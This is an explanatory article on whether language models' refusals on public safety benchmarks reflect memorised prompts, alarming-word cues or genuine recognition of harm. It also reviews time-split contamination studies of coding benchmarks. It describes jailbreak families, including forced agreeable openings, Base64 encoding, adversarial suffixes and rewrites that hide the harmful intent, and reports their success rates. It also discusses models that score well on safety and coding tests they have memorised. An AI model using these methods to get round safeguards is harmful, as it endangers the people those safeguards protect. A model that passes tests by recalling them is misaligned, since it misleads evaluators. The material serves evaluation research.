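# Memorised and generalised refusal in language models: what temporal and paraphrase holdouts can show

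## Refusals, published attacks and held-out tests

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a very large body of text, and some of what they learn could help someone commit fraud or write malware. Developers therefore train them to refuse certain requests. People have looked for ways around these refusals since the first chatbots came out, and a prompt that gets past one is commonly called a jailbreak. Researchers publish collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks, and run them against new models to see how often each model refuses.

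A refusal looks the same to the user whatever its cause. A model may decline a published attack because the request is harmful, because it contains words like "bomb" or "steal", or because its training data paired that exact prompt with a refusal. The difference shows only when someone writes a new attack, so evaluators try to detect it beforehand by testing on prompts the model cannot have trained on.

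### How models learn to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge sample of web pages, books and code. Refusal comes later, in fine-tuning. In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests, writes the desired reply to each, and trains the model to produce it. For harmful requests, that reply is a refusal. The data in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) contain two harmless prompts for every harmful one, and each harmful prompt gets a refusal drawn at random from twenty stock sentences such as "I can't assist with that." Larger sets add disguised requests. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers turned every plain harmful request in their collection into a jailbreak, then added harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, so that models would not learn to refuse everything that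 looks suspicious.

In preference training, a person or another model judges which of two replies is better, and training makes the better kind more likely. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual variants: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate model of the judge's preferences.

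Adversarial training uses attacks on a model to train it. Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with the opening of the reply an attacker would want. At every step, a search program optimised a few of the attacks against the current model. An update then made the attacker's reply less likely and one fixed refusal sentence more likely. The update also included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

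Each of these methods rewards refusal on certain inputs without giving the model a definition of harm. The model can therefore learn to refuse based on any feature of those inputs that predicts the reward, such as the request's purpose, vocabulary or exact text.

### Scoring a refusal test

The evaluator sends a set of harmful prompts to the model, records the replies and passes them to a judge, usually another language model. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that the judge scores as having drawn harmful help. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, for a harmful behaviour y and N attack prompts x₁ to x_N,

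ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's reply and c is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in it and 0 otherwise. Fourteen successes in 200 attempts make an attack success rate of 7 percent.

The two rates need not add up to 100 percent, because a model can fail to refuse and still give no help. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, therefore used a third label, "unclear", for cases such as a model that explains bath bombs when the question was about real ones. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, replaced the yes-or-no judgment with a graded score:

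score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two marks run from 0 to 1. A rambling answer with nothing usable in it scores zero, just like a refusal. Some evaluators report unsafe content and refusals separately. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for example, uses a different classifier for each on the same set of replies.

Small choices in testing can change these numbers considerably. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the reply shown to the older, phrase-matching judges could change the attack success rate by up to 30 percent. Judges also make mistakes. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran the same 440 prompts five times through the same model, with the usual randomness in its replies, and got scores that varied enough to affect a researcher's conclusion. The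 number of attacks tried matters too. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 on 47.4 percent of requests with one attack, and on 86.6 percent when they counted a request as a success if any of four attacks worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons use attack success rates that, like these two, measure different things.

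### Payloads, templates and four kinds of novelty

Most attacks have two parts. The payload is the harmful request, and the template is the reusable wrapper meant to get it answered. In Zou and colleagues' attack, the payload is unchanged and the template is a string of near-gibberish that a search program finds and adds at the end. Souly and colleagues make the same division between a "forbidden prompt" and the "jailbroken prompt" made from it. An attack string is the exact wording of the whole attack, as published. An attack family is every attack that relies on the same idea, whatever its wording. For example, hiding the request in a code is one family, and making the model begin its reply with words of agreement is another.

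A prompt can be new in only one respect, so "the model refused a new attack" may mean any of four things.

The least demanding case is a new payload in a known template. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 others. On Llama-2 it succeeded on 88 percent of the first group and 84 percent of the second, so its success depended little on the particular request. A defence that had learned to spot that suffix would presumably work on new payloads just as easily, even if it could not recognise what was being requested.

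A new wording changes the text but keeps the idea and the aim. One of Zou's co-authors rephrased each request for which their suffixes had failed on GPT-3.5, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them answered. A new template from a known family changes the form of the attack but keeps the method, as when a model trained on requests in one cipher is given a request in another.

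A new family of attacks relies on an idea that safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues argue that such attacks can work so well because pretraining covers far more ground than safety training, so a model may be able to read an encoded instruction without ever having learned to refuse one. They call this "mismatched generalization". They tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both now long superseded, on 32 requests taken or adapted from the developers' own adversarial testing, material of the kind that had informed the models' safety training. Their new attacks drew answers to all 32, so the familiarity of the requests did not protect either model when the templates were unfamiliar.

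### Memorised, cue-based and generalised refusal

Suppose a restaurant trains its chatbot never to give away the recipe for its house sauce. The training data include the question "What is the secret recipe for the house sauce?" followed by a refusal. Three quite different habits would produce that refusal.

A memorised refusal depends on that string, or a close copy, having appeared in training. A cue-based refusal responds to alarming words or a familiar format, whether or not the request is harmful. Here the cue might be the phrase "secret recipe". A generalised refusal responds to the harm in the request, here the loss of the recipe, and still occurs with new wordings and new families.

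| Question to the chatbot | Memorised | Cue-based | Generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the secret recipe for the house sauce?" | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| "What should I buy to make your sauce at home, and how much of each?" | answers | answers | refuses |
| "What is the secret recipe for a happy marriage?" | answers | refuses | answers |

The question from the training data cannot distinguish between the three habits. The shopping question identifies generalised refusal, and the marriage question identifies refusal triggered by the cue. The marriage question is a benign twin, which is a harmless request in the same format or wording as a harmful one. Real models mix the habits, and one model may refuse different requests for different reasons.

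Testing a model on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones can change how we interpret a good safety score. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) found in *JailbreakBench* that two of their four attacks never succeeded against Llama-2. The model also refused more than 60 percent of 100 harmless requests on matching topics, while Vicuna, a less guarded model, refused 9 percent. Some of the harmless requests were borderline, but a model that refuses most of them is probably reacting to more than harm.

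### The public benchmarks and their descent

Much of the published evidence on refusal comes from four sets of prompts. The first, AdvBench, appeared in July 2023 with the suffix attack. It contains 500 harmful instructions (520 in the version that later papers use), each one sentence long, such as a request for a tutorial on identity theft. It also contains 500 harmful statements. Zou and colleagues wrote 50 of the instructions by hand, showed them five at a time to a model without safety training, and had it generate the other instructions.

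HarmBench followed in February 2024 with 510 items. Its 200 "standard" behaviours are modelled on AdvBench and the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. Another 100 come with a passage of context, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 110 include an image. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 410 items as a test set and barred developers of attacks and defences from tuning on them or on anything with the same meaning.

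StrongREJECT, from the same month, has 313 questions that are more specific than AdvBench's and have answers a grader can check. About 70 percent are new, and *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) counts 25 taken directly from AdvBench. JailbreakBench, from April 2024, has 100 behaviours: 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench or the competition before it, and 55 of its own. It also includes a benign counterpart for each behaviour and a public archive of successful attack strings. The later SORRY-Bench combines and extends ten earlier benchmarks, and Fraser and colleagues took the 440 prompts for their repeated runs from it.

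So good results on several of these sets are not independent confirmations, because a model trained on AdvBench has also trained on part of the others. AdvBench's items also resemble one another and rely on alarming words. Researchers still use it heavily. It was one of two main safety tests in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), with HarmBench and JailbreakBench as supplements. Scores on some of the older sets have little room left to rise. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports June 2026 results for HELM Safety, a suite that runs many models through the same tests. Pass rates were 0.92 to 0.94 on the saturated refusal sets and 0.67 on HarmBench, counting a pass only when two judges both gave full marks.

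### How test items reach the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or material derived from them, in training data. The benchmarks are on public websites and papers quote from them, so an ordinary web crawl can collect them. Safety datasets are a more direct route because they pair prompts with refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared a safety training corpus with three refusal tests. It found 2 of AdvBench's 520 prompts in the corpus, 3 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, and 196 of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, 185 of them word for word. Contamination from the same corpus can thus be trivial for one test and serious for another. Outsiders can rarely check this for a commercial model, because its training data are secret.

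Published attack strings reach training by design. Chao and colleagues offer their archive as a starting set for adversarial training and expect it to make models safer. Researchers also warn developers before publication, as Zou and colleagues did when they sent their results to the companies concerned. They predicted that the printed examples would probably stop working. Chao and colleagues later tried a popular role-play template that succeeded on 90 percent of requests with Vicuna and on none with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They thought OpenAI had probably patched it. They may be right, but the template also scored zero on Llama-2, which is not an OpenAI model, so its failure on the GPT models does not by itself prove a patch.

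The effect on a score is the same as in a test of ability. A model that has seen a programming problem with its solution can reproduce the solution without being able to solve similar problems. A model that has seen a harmful prompt with a refusal can reproduce the refusal, and more cheaply, since one stock sentence is the right answer to every item. If a share k of the test is contaminated, and the model refuses a share m of the familiar items and g of the fresh ones, the measured refusal rate is

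R = k × m + (1 − k) × g.

At the BeaverTails overlap, k = 0.196, a model that refused every familiar prompt and 70 percent of fresh ones would score about 76 percent.

The effect of exposure during pretraining is harder to predict. A web page that lists harmful requests may not include refusals, and an archive of successful jailbreaks includes the harmful answers, so training on such text could even make a model more compliant.

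### Three kinds of holdout

A holdout is a set of test items that the developer or evaluator keeps out of training. A temporal holdout consists of items that first appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A model can have more than one cutoff, because safety training often continues long after pretraining has stopped. Commercial models also change while in service, which is why Wei and colleagues collected all their replies from each model within six days. If an item first appeared after the cutoff, the model can't have trained on that exact string unless it circulated privately earlier, but the idea behind it may be old. Later attacks may also be stronger, so an evaluator needs a control model, a comparable model with no exposure to the test items, to estimate how hard the items are.

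A paraphrase holdout consists of reworded items that keep the meaning and aim of the originals. It directly tests whether refusals depend on memorised strings. It also detects cue-based refusal, but only if the rewording removes the cues.

A family holdout consists of attack families that were absent from training. It is the most demanding of the three holdouts and the hardest for an outsider to build, because the builder must know which families the training contained. Researchers who know this can also check the effect of wording in the same test. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the training and test sets for detectors of harmful prompts came from the same collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers selected 412 test prompts that shared very few word pairs with the training set and used attack strategies absent from it. On these prompts, accuracy fell by two to three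 points on a 100-point scale that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. Familiar wording and strategies together accounted for only a small part of those detectors' score, although the 412 prompts still came from the shared collection.

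## Three views of what a high refusal score shows

The drop of two or three points on those 412 prompts is small. Other researchers have found far larger drops between public prompts and new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten safety classifiers on both kinds, and the best of them fell from 91 percent accuracy on public prompts to 34 percent on newly written ones. The classifier may have recognised the public prompts, or the new ones may have been harder. Some statisticians hold that the two scores cannot show which explanation is right, however far apart they are.

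### Why safety training fails: the 2023 account

The recognition and difficulty explanations both start from the theory in *Jailbroken*, where Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two failures of safety training.

Wei and colleagues call one cause of successful jailbreaks competing objectives. A developer trains the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. One family of attacks tells the model to open its reply with words of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply opens with agreement, a refusal is a very unlikely continuation. Wei and colleagues checked this by changing only the required opening words. The attack succeeded against GPT-4 on 22 percent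 of their 32 requests, and on 6 percent when the required opening was just "Hello!"

They argue that the conflict is part of the training objective. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system on which GPT-4 builds, learned by maximising roughly

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text),

where β and γ are weights. Refusals can earn reward, but the other two terms pull the model back towards its earlier habits. A larger model or more data leaves that trade-off in place.

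The other failure is the mismatched generalisation described earlier, where a model's abilities extend beyond its safety training. Greater ability can make this worse. GPT-3.5 could not follow requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, but GPT-4 could, and it gave harmful answers to about a third of the 32 such requests. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

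When a model answers a new attack, the two failures have different implications for its earlier refusals. Under mismatched generalisation, nothing in the prompt triggered a refusal, which suggests that the earlier refusals depended on familiar features. Under competing objectives, the model may have detected the harm and still complied because other training outweighed it, so its earlier refusals could have been genuine. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' internals, so they could confirm their account only indirectly.

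One of their results looks like cue-based refusal. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and they cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. But it also refused a harmless control request placed in the same templates, while other types of attack succeeded.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reviews experiments in which models refused a harmful question when it was open-ended but answered it when it was multiple choice. Either failure could explain this, because a demand for a single letter leaves no room for a refusal, and safety training may contain few such questions. The paper looks inside models for the cause, which it says the earlier experiments did not do. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, still described the mechanisms behind jailbreaks as poorly understood.

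Another addition is a way to separate good judgment from mere readiness to refuse. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies signal detection theory to 13 models. Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the refusal rate on harmless ones. The standard measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model tells the two kinds of request apart better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. A model that refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones has about the same d′ as a model that refuses 99 percent and 41 percent. In the study, changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, affected c more than d′. So a developer can raise a refusal score with no memorisation at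 all, and with no better recognition of harm.

### The case that scores reflect recognition

Golchin and Wetter argue that publicly available safety datasets mostly measure how models react to "triggering cues", words and phrases with openly negative or sensitive connotations. Some, like "steal", have that connotation by themselves, while others, like "without getting caught", acquire it in a harmful request. They say real attackers hide their purpose and seldom write this way. The datasets are also repetitive. When Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of near-duplicates, AdvBench shrank from 520 items to 207.

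They then had a language model rewrite the requests to imply the harmful purpose instead of stating it. Across ten models, the average attack success rate on AdvBench rose from about 4 percent to 88 percent. They developed the method on public prompts, but it succeeded against every model they tried, so they infer that developers' private tests and safety training probably rely on similar cues.

Young's argument is about memorised strings as much as cues. The classifiers may have trained on the public benchmarks, so Young wants to judge classifiers mainly by how well they handle new prompts instead of by overall accuracy.

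Wedd gives the boldest version of the memorisation view in *Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You*: "The model learns what AdvBench looks like, not what harm looks like." Wedd argues that safety datasets that include AdvBench teach a model to refuse particular phrasings and little else. Wedd wrote six families of attacks in a private repository and found that one small model, Qwen3-8b, refused most of AdvBench and almost none of the new attacks.

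### The case that refusal carries over

Nobody seems to have written out the opposing view in full, but it is implicit in much of the work on defences. Harmful requests share features that a model can learn from examples, so training on some attacks should make others less successful. New attacks still succeed because people design them to beat current defences. On this view, we should expect a model to refuse new prompts less often than old ones, even if it never saw the old ones in training.

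The best support comes from experiments in which researchers controlled the training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text. Trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected about 96 percent of attacks on average. Adding two kinds of jailbreak to the training data made almost no difference. The defence also let through more than 98 percent of benign prompts.

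Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, set out to block whole classes of jailbreak after seeing a single example of each. They had a model generate many imitations of the example and trained an input filter on them. The success rate of unseen variants fell by a factor of more than 15. Peng and colleagues call these variants "out-of-distribution", but each is a new template, such as a different cipher, from a family the filter was trained on.

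Model rankings offer more support for generalisation. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that did well on a fixed refusal test also tended to do well on freshly generated prompts and on mutated ones, with correlations a little above 0.6. If public scores reflected almost nothing but memorised strings, the rankings should not hold on new prompts. However, models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless borderline ones, with a correlation of 0.84, so some of what carries over may be a general readiness to refuse.

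### The case that a gap needs an outside reference

Two groups working on other kinds of test have questioned whether a difference between scores can reveal memorisation at all. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) studies tests in which a model "forecasts" events whose outcomes are already known. A good score may come from skill, from leakage (the model's training data described the outcome), or from recency (models legitimately know more about the period near their training cutoff). Leakage and recency both depend on the cutoff, so a drop in scores after it could come from either.

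Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone are consistent with any amount of leakage from zero up to the limit of the scoring scale. Adding more questions of the same kind does not narrow that range. Flat scores over time do not rule out leakage either, since leakage before the cutoff can offset a difference in difficulty. To measure leakage, an evaluator needs something from outside the test, either a precisely known cutoff at which to look for a sudden jump or a clean control model whose performance would change over time in the same way. They argue that paraphrases can help detect leakage but not measure it.

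A separate group, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), reached a related conclusion by experiment in *Test of Time*. They made two kinds of question from the same mathematics and physics papers. Most models did worse on fill-in-the-blank questions copied from the abstracts when the papers were published after the model's training cutoff. There was no such drop on questions that a language model had written from the theorems. Both kinds of question came from papers that were equally available for training, so the drop depended on how the researchers produced the questions. Rewriting programming problems with known dates also removed the drop.

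Neither group studied refusals. To apply their argument to refusal tests is therefore an inference, though a fairly direct one. As before, let k be the share of old attacks that were in training and m the refusal rate on those. Let g_old and g_new be the rates at which the model would refuse old and new attacks it had never seen. The gap between the two measured refusal rates is

R_old − R_new = k × (m − g_old) + (g_old − g_new).

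The first term is memorisation and the second is difficulty. Suppose a model refuses 70 percent of old attacks and 40 percent of new ones. If half the old attacks were in its training data, and the model refuses all of those and 40 percent of the rest, memorisation explains the whole gap. If none were in its training data and the old attacks were easier, difficulty explains the whole gap. Testing thousands more attacks of each kind would not distinguish these cases, because both produce the same two percentages.

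The difficulty term can also have the opposite sign. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 private ones. The 28 models tested scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions. The paper concludes that the public questions are no easier, and notes that the comparison is not a test of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five forms of contamination and finds that a private test set deals with only one.

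Refusals may be harder to analyse than forecasts in one respect. Zhang and Stadie's basic model assumes that leaked information improves a score, which may not hold for refusals. Libert and Henselmans (2026), in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, tested models on a published insider-trading scenario and on rewordings of it. Llama 3.3 refused most of the rewordings but went along with the exact published version about 85 percent of the time. Libert and Henselmans suspect that the model saw the published version in training, but they have not shown that this was the cause. If they are right, m can be lower than g_old, which makes the memorisation term negative.

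### What each kind of recognition predicts

The table shows the expected behaviour of a model with only one habit, assuming that the published string contains alarming words and appeared in training with a refusal.

| Test item | String recognition | Cue recognition | Harm recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published string | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Light paraphrase | answers | refuses | refuses |
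| Rewrite without alarming words | answers | answers | refuses |
| New family | answers | refuses if the alarming words are still visible | refuses unless the attack hides the harm or outweighs the refusal |
| Benign twin | answers | refuses | answers |

No single row separates all three hypotheses, because each test has only two outcomes. The published string does not distinguish any of them. A light paraphrase cannot distinguish cue recognition from harm recognition. A rewrite without alarming words cannot distinguish string recognition from cue recognition, and a benign twin cannot distinguish string recognition from harm recognition. In principle, using both a light paraphrase and a benign twin is enough, because only a model that recognises harm refuses the paraphrase and answers the twin.

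Peng and colleagues also built a filter from regular expressions, which match patterns of characters without any understanding of the request. Given one example of each attack strategy, the filter cut the success rate of attacks with new payloads more than fifteenfold. Its performance fell much more than the trained classifier's when the attacks changed form. String matching can therefore catch much more than exact copies, and it may still catch a paraphrase that keeps the template.

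The new-family row has a more serious problem. A test made up only of new attacks cannot distinguish a model that memorised its refusals from one that recognises harm but is overridden by a strong enough attack, because both will answer.

Rewrites have a similar weakness, because removing the alarming words also makes the harm less explicit. A model that recognises harm only when it is explicit will therefore behave like one that reacts to the words alone. Golchin and Wetter's rewriting also moves many requests into a game or a fictional world. Their result shows that refusals fail under these combined changes, but the share of failures due to vocabulary alone is unknown.

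A carefully built benign twin gives better evidence on this point. *RefusalBench* (2026) has 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in each set frame the task in the same way and differ only in level of risk. Its makers also checked that no technical keyword appeared at only one risk level. If a model refuses the riskiest prompt and answers the safest, neither the format nor a single telltale keyword can be the reason, though a combination of words still could be.

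### Where the views part

The three camps would interpret the results of *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) differently. The benchmark updates a set of safety prompts from 2024. Under the same judge, 14 models scored on average 0.06 lower on the new prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its makers conclude that the new prompts are harder. Someone who suspects recognition would reply that the models may have seen the old prompts in training, since those had been public for about two years. Zhang and Stadie's argument implies that the averages support neither explanation without a model known to be clean. Llama 3.3 is nearly such a model, since Zhang and colleagues list its knowledge cutoff as December 2023. It scored slightly higher on the new prompts, which is weak evidence that the other models recognised the old ones. But its safety training may have ended later, and the only other model to improve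 was the much newer Claude Haiku 4.5.

A wording gap is stronger evidence, because the payload stays the same. If the refusal rate drops sharply after a light paraphrase that is no harder to refuse, the model was relying on the wording. The disagreement is over how much a rewrite may change before it becomes a new attack.

The dispute over a novelty gap is about whether the comparison model is a valid control. Wedd accepts that the private families are more sophisticated than AdvBench's one-line requests, and so compares models. Nemotron-3-nano-30b also did worse on the new families, but its gap was 33 points, compared with 83 for Qwen, and Wedd attributes the extra 50 points to contamination. Zhang and Stadie recommend this kind of comparison, but it works only if Nemotron is uncontaminated and the change in difficulty affects both models equally. Wedd doesn't show that either condition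 holds. Nemotron may also have trained on AdvBench, and the new attacks are set in robotics, which the two models may handle differently.

The need for an outside reference does not settle whether training on some attacks protects against others. If refusals depend on recognising familiar strings and cues, protection should not extend to attacks that lack them. The *AttentionSwitch* result suggests that it does extend further, but many jailbreaks leave the harmful request readable, so a detector of alarming words would also catch them. *PsychoSafe* (2026) shows that transfer is not automatic. It fine-tuned a model to refuse in a psychologically informed way, and the model did very well on SORRY-Bench, even on prompts it had not been trained on. However, it refused 17 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, compared with 59 percent before the fine-tuning.

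## Time-split tests of programming ability

Programming contests suit a temporal holdout well. Websites such as Codeforces, LeetCode and AtCoder regularly publish new problems with public dates, and thousands of contestants find out within hours whether a problem makes sense. A computer can mark a model's answer by running the program on test inputs. Refusal tests are harder to date and mark, because an attack may circulate before anyone publishes it and a judge has to interpret the reply.

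A time split compares a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single program written by the model passes every test. If the model has memorised older problems, which often appear online with solutions, the score should fall at the cutoff.

A time-split test needs the correct training cutoff date. As with attacks, a fall in scores after that date could also mean that the newer problems are harder. Contest sites do not guarantee constant difficulty, so each study's conclusions depend heavily on how it handles any changes.

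### GPT-4 and the September 2021 cutoff

In March 2023 the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed this up on a large scale in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, using Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, from 2001 to 2023. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both had a stated cutoff of September 2021.

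The models wrote programs to solve the Codeforces problems but had to give the final answers to the Project Euler problems directly. Each of these answers is usually a single number that people normally write code to find.

A drop in the average score would have left difficulty as a possible explanation, so Roberts and colleagues also measured how widely each problem had spread. They counted mentions of its name or number in public repositories on GitHub, where programmers share code, and fitted a regression of the form

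success ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × after cutoff.

This analysis estimates the effects of difficulty and GitHub presence separately for problems from before and after the cutoff. If a model learned solutions from the web, it should do better on widely copied problems, but only if the copies existed when its training data was collected.

The Codeforces results fit that prediction. Among 6,738 older problems, GPT-4's odds of passing a test case rose by 4.5 percent with each unit of the logarithm of GitHub presence. Among 1,378 newer problems, the effect was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −1.4 to +1.4 percent, which excludes the earlier figure. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the effect was 2.5 percent for older problems and a statistically insignificant 1.4 percent for newer ones. Roberts and colleagues suggest that later rounds of GPT-3.5-Turbo's training may have included some of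 the newer problems.

On Project Euler, GPT-4's odds of solving a problem rose by 47.8 percent per unit before the cutoff. Neither model solved any of the 70-odd problems released after it. Recall is a plausible explanation, since a model that cannot run a program has few other ways to find the right number, but the newer problems may also have been harder. A regression cannot estimate an effect after the cutoff because every score is zero.

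The Codeforces result is more informative, though the effect is small, because a general rise in difficulty would lower scores after the cutoff but would not explain why a problem's popularity stopped predicting whether GPT-4 solved it. Some unmeasured quality could still make problems both popular and easy, with the pattern missing after the cutoff because newer problems had not had time to spread. Roberts and colleagues say they cannot rule out such a factor. Harder problems had lower pass rates both before and after the cutoff, so GPT-4 was not just reciting memorised solutions.

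Their more direct tests of memory gave less support. They gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title, and the answers were no better for problems that appeared more widely on GitHub. The models were slightly worse at recalling the topic tags Codeforces had attached to those problems, perhaps because people who copy a problem leave out its tags.

### LiveCodeBench and the fall after August 2023

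Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built a standing benchmark, *LiveCodeBench*, around the time split. It then held 511 problems published between May 2023 and May 2024: 267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces. They sampled ten programs per problem from each of 52 models and plotted scores by the month in which the problems were published. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator uses only problems published after the later of their two training cutoffs.

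The clearest result came from a 33-billion-parameter coding model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in autumn 2023. Its score fell steeply on LeetCode problems published after August of that year. The base model, which had only been pretrained, went from about 60 percent on the May problems to about zero on the September ones, so it probably saw the earlier problems in pretraining. The collection has only about 18 LeetCode problems per month, so a monthly score can easily move ten points by chance, but hardly sixty. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, around its training cutoff. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5 percent on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3 percent on later ones.

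On AtCoder problems the scores stayed fairly level, except perhaps in May and June. Jain and colleagues do not establish why. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek's training data contained many LeetCode problems with solutions and few from AtCoder. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed that their models scored higher on the LeetCode contests of July and August, and acknowledged that contamination was possible. The problem format may also have contributed, though nobody has tested this. LeetCode supplies starter code with a named function to complete, which could prompt a model to recall a solution, while an AtCoder program reads input and prints output.

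If the DeepSeek model had simply been weaker on all recent problems, its AtCoder scores should have fallen too. GPT-4-Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, before the oldest problem in the collection, and its scores showed no comparable fall, so the LeetCode problems probably did not become much harder in September. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed a later release and found jumps at the cutoffs of two other models and at no other date they tried.

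Few time splits have controls this good. The equivalent for refusals would be a model that refuses attacks published in one public archive before its cutoff but not those published there afterwards. Its refusal rate for attacks from other sources would stay steady across the cutoff, and an older model would show no change on the same archive.

Jain and colleagues also compared models' scores on their easy problems with scores on a stricter-tested version of HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short programming tasks from 2021. The smallest fine-tuned DeepSeek model scored 59.8 percent on HumanEval and 26.3 percent on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Other fine-tuned open models showed similar gaps, while base models and commercial models mostly scored about the same on both. This pattern suggests that the fine-tuning data resembled HumanEval, though it may not have included the actual HumanEval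 problems.

### How the live benchmark aged

A time-split benchmark remains a holdout only while someone keeps adding new problems. As of July 2026, the latest public release of LiveCodeBench was still the sixth, according to systems-analysis.ru. Its 1,055 problems were published between May 2023 and April 2025, so a model trained in 2026 could have had all of them in its training data.

Researchers still use LiveCodeBench. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports results on 454 problems dated August 2024 to May 2025, and *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026), which appeared in November, uses 131 problems from February to April 2025. Using the benchmark no longer guarantees that the problems are unseen, since that depends on the model under test. Vals AI has also stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. On its results page, *LiveCodeBench* (2026),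 Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.52 percent on September 1, 2026.

LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder successor, adds problems daily. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports scores on it by quarter, with 166 problems for the first quarter of 2025 and 167 for the second. This at least lets readers discard the quarters whose problems could have been in a given model's training data, but each quarter's sample is small.

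Dates can also mislead when someone fine-tunes an old base model on data containing problems from after its official cutoff. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) searched public post-training datasets, which developers use to fine-tune models after pretraining, for exact copies of benchmark items. At least two of the datasets contained problems from LiveCodeBench's fifth release. Fine-tuning data could easily include refusal examples from after a model's cutoff too.

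A time split is no longer possible for older benchmarks. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined tests in which a model repairs bugs in real software. Most of the repairs date from before 2023, and nearly all leading models have cutoffs in 2024 or later. The paper instead uses a detector to flag items that a model has probably seen, and calibrates it on software published after each model's cutoff. Commercial models scored significantly lower on the unflagged items. Some of that drop could be due to difficulty, since a model may also reproduce a repair closely because it is obvious, in which case the detector would flag easy items and leave harder ones.

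### A sweep of cut years

Some tests of more recent models have not shown a drop like DeepSeek's. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 322 "interactive" contest problems for *InteractBench*, in which the program must discover a hidden part of the data by sending a limited number of queries to a judge program. They computed the average pass@1 on all problems from year Y onwards and looked for a sudden drop as Y moved forward, rather than relying on published cutoffs.

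Li and colleagues plotted scores over time for six configurations. Three were commercial models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5), and three were open-weight models, one from DeepSeek and two from the Qwen family. All six curves changed gradually, so the researchers cautiously conclude that no single sharp boundary in time drives the scores.

The method would probably miss a moderate drop, though. Each point on the curve is an average over every later year, so a sudden change gets spread out. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of problems from each of ten years, and a model solves 60 percent of those from the first nine years and 40 percent of those from the last. With n years left in the average, the score is

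60 − 20/n.

That gives 58 percent at the start, 56 percent with five years left and 50 percent with two. A sudden 20-point drop now appears as a gradual decline, and only the last point on the curve shows its full size. The curve would also be smooth if nearly all the problems came out before a model's cutoff, because the model could have seen nearly all of them. The sweep is good evidence against a drop as large as DeepSeek's in the middle of the period, but much weaker evidence about contamination spread evenly over the years.

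### Same papers, different questions

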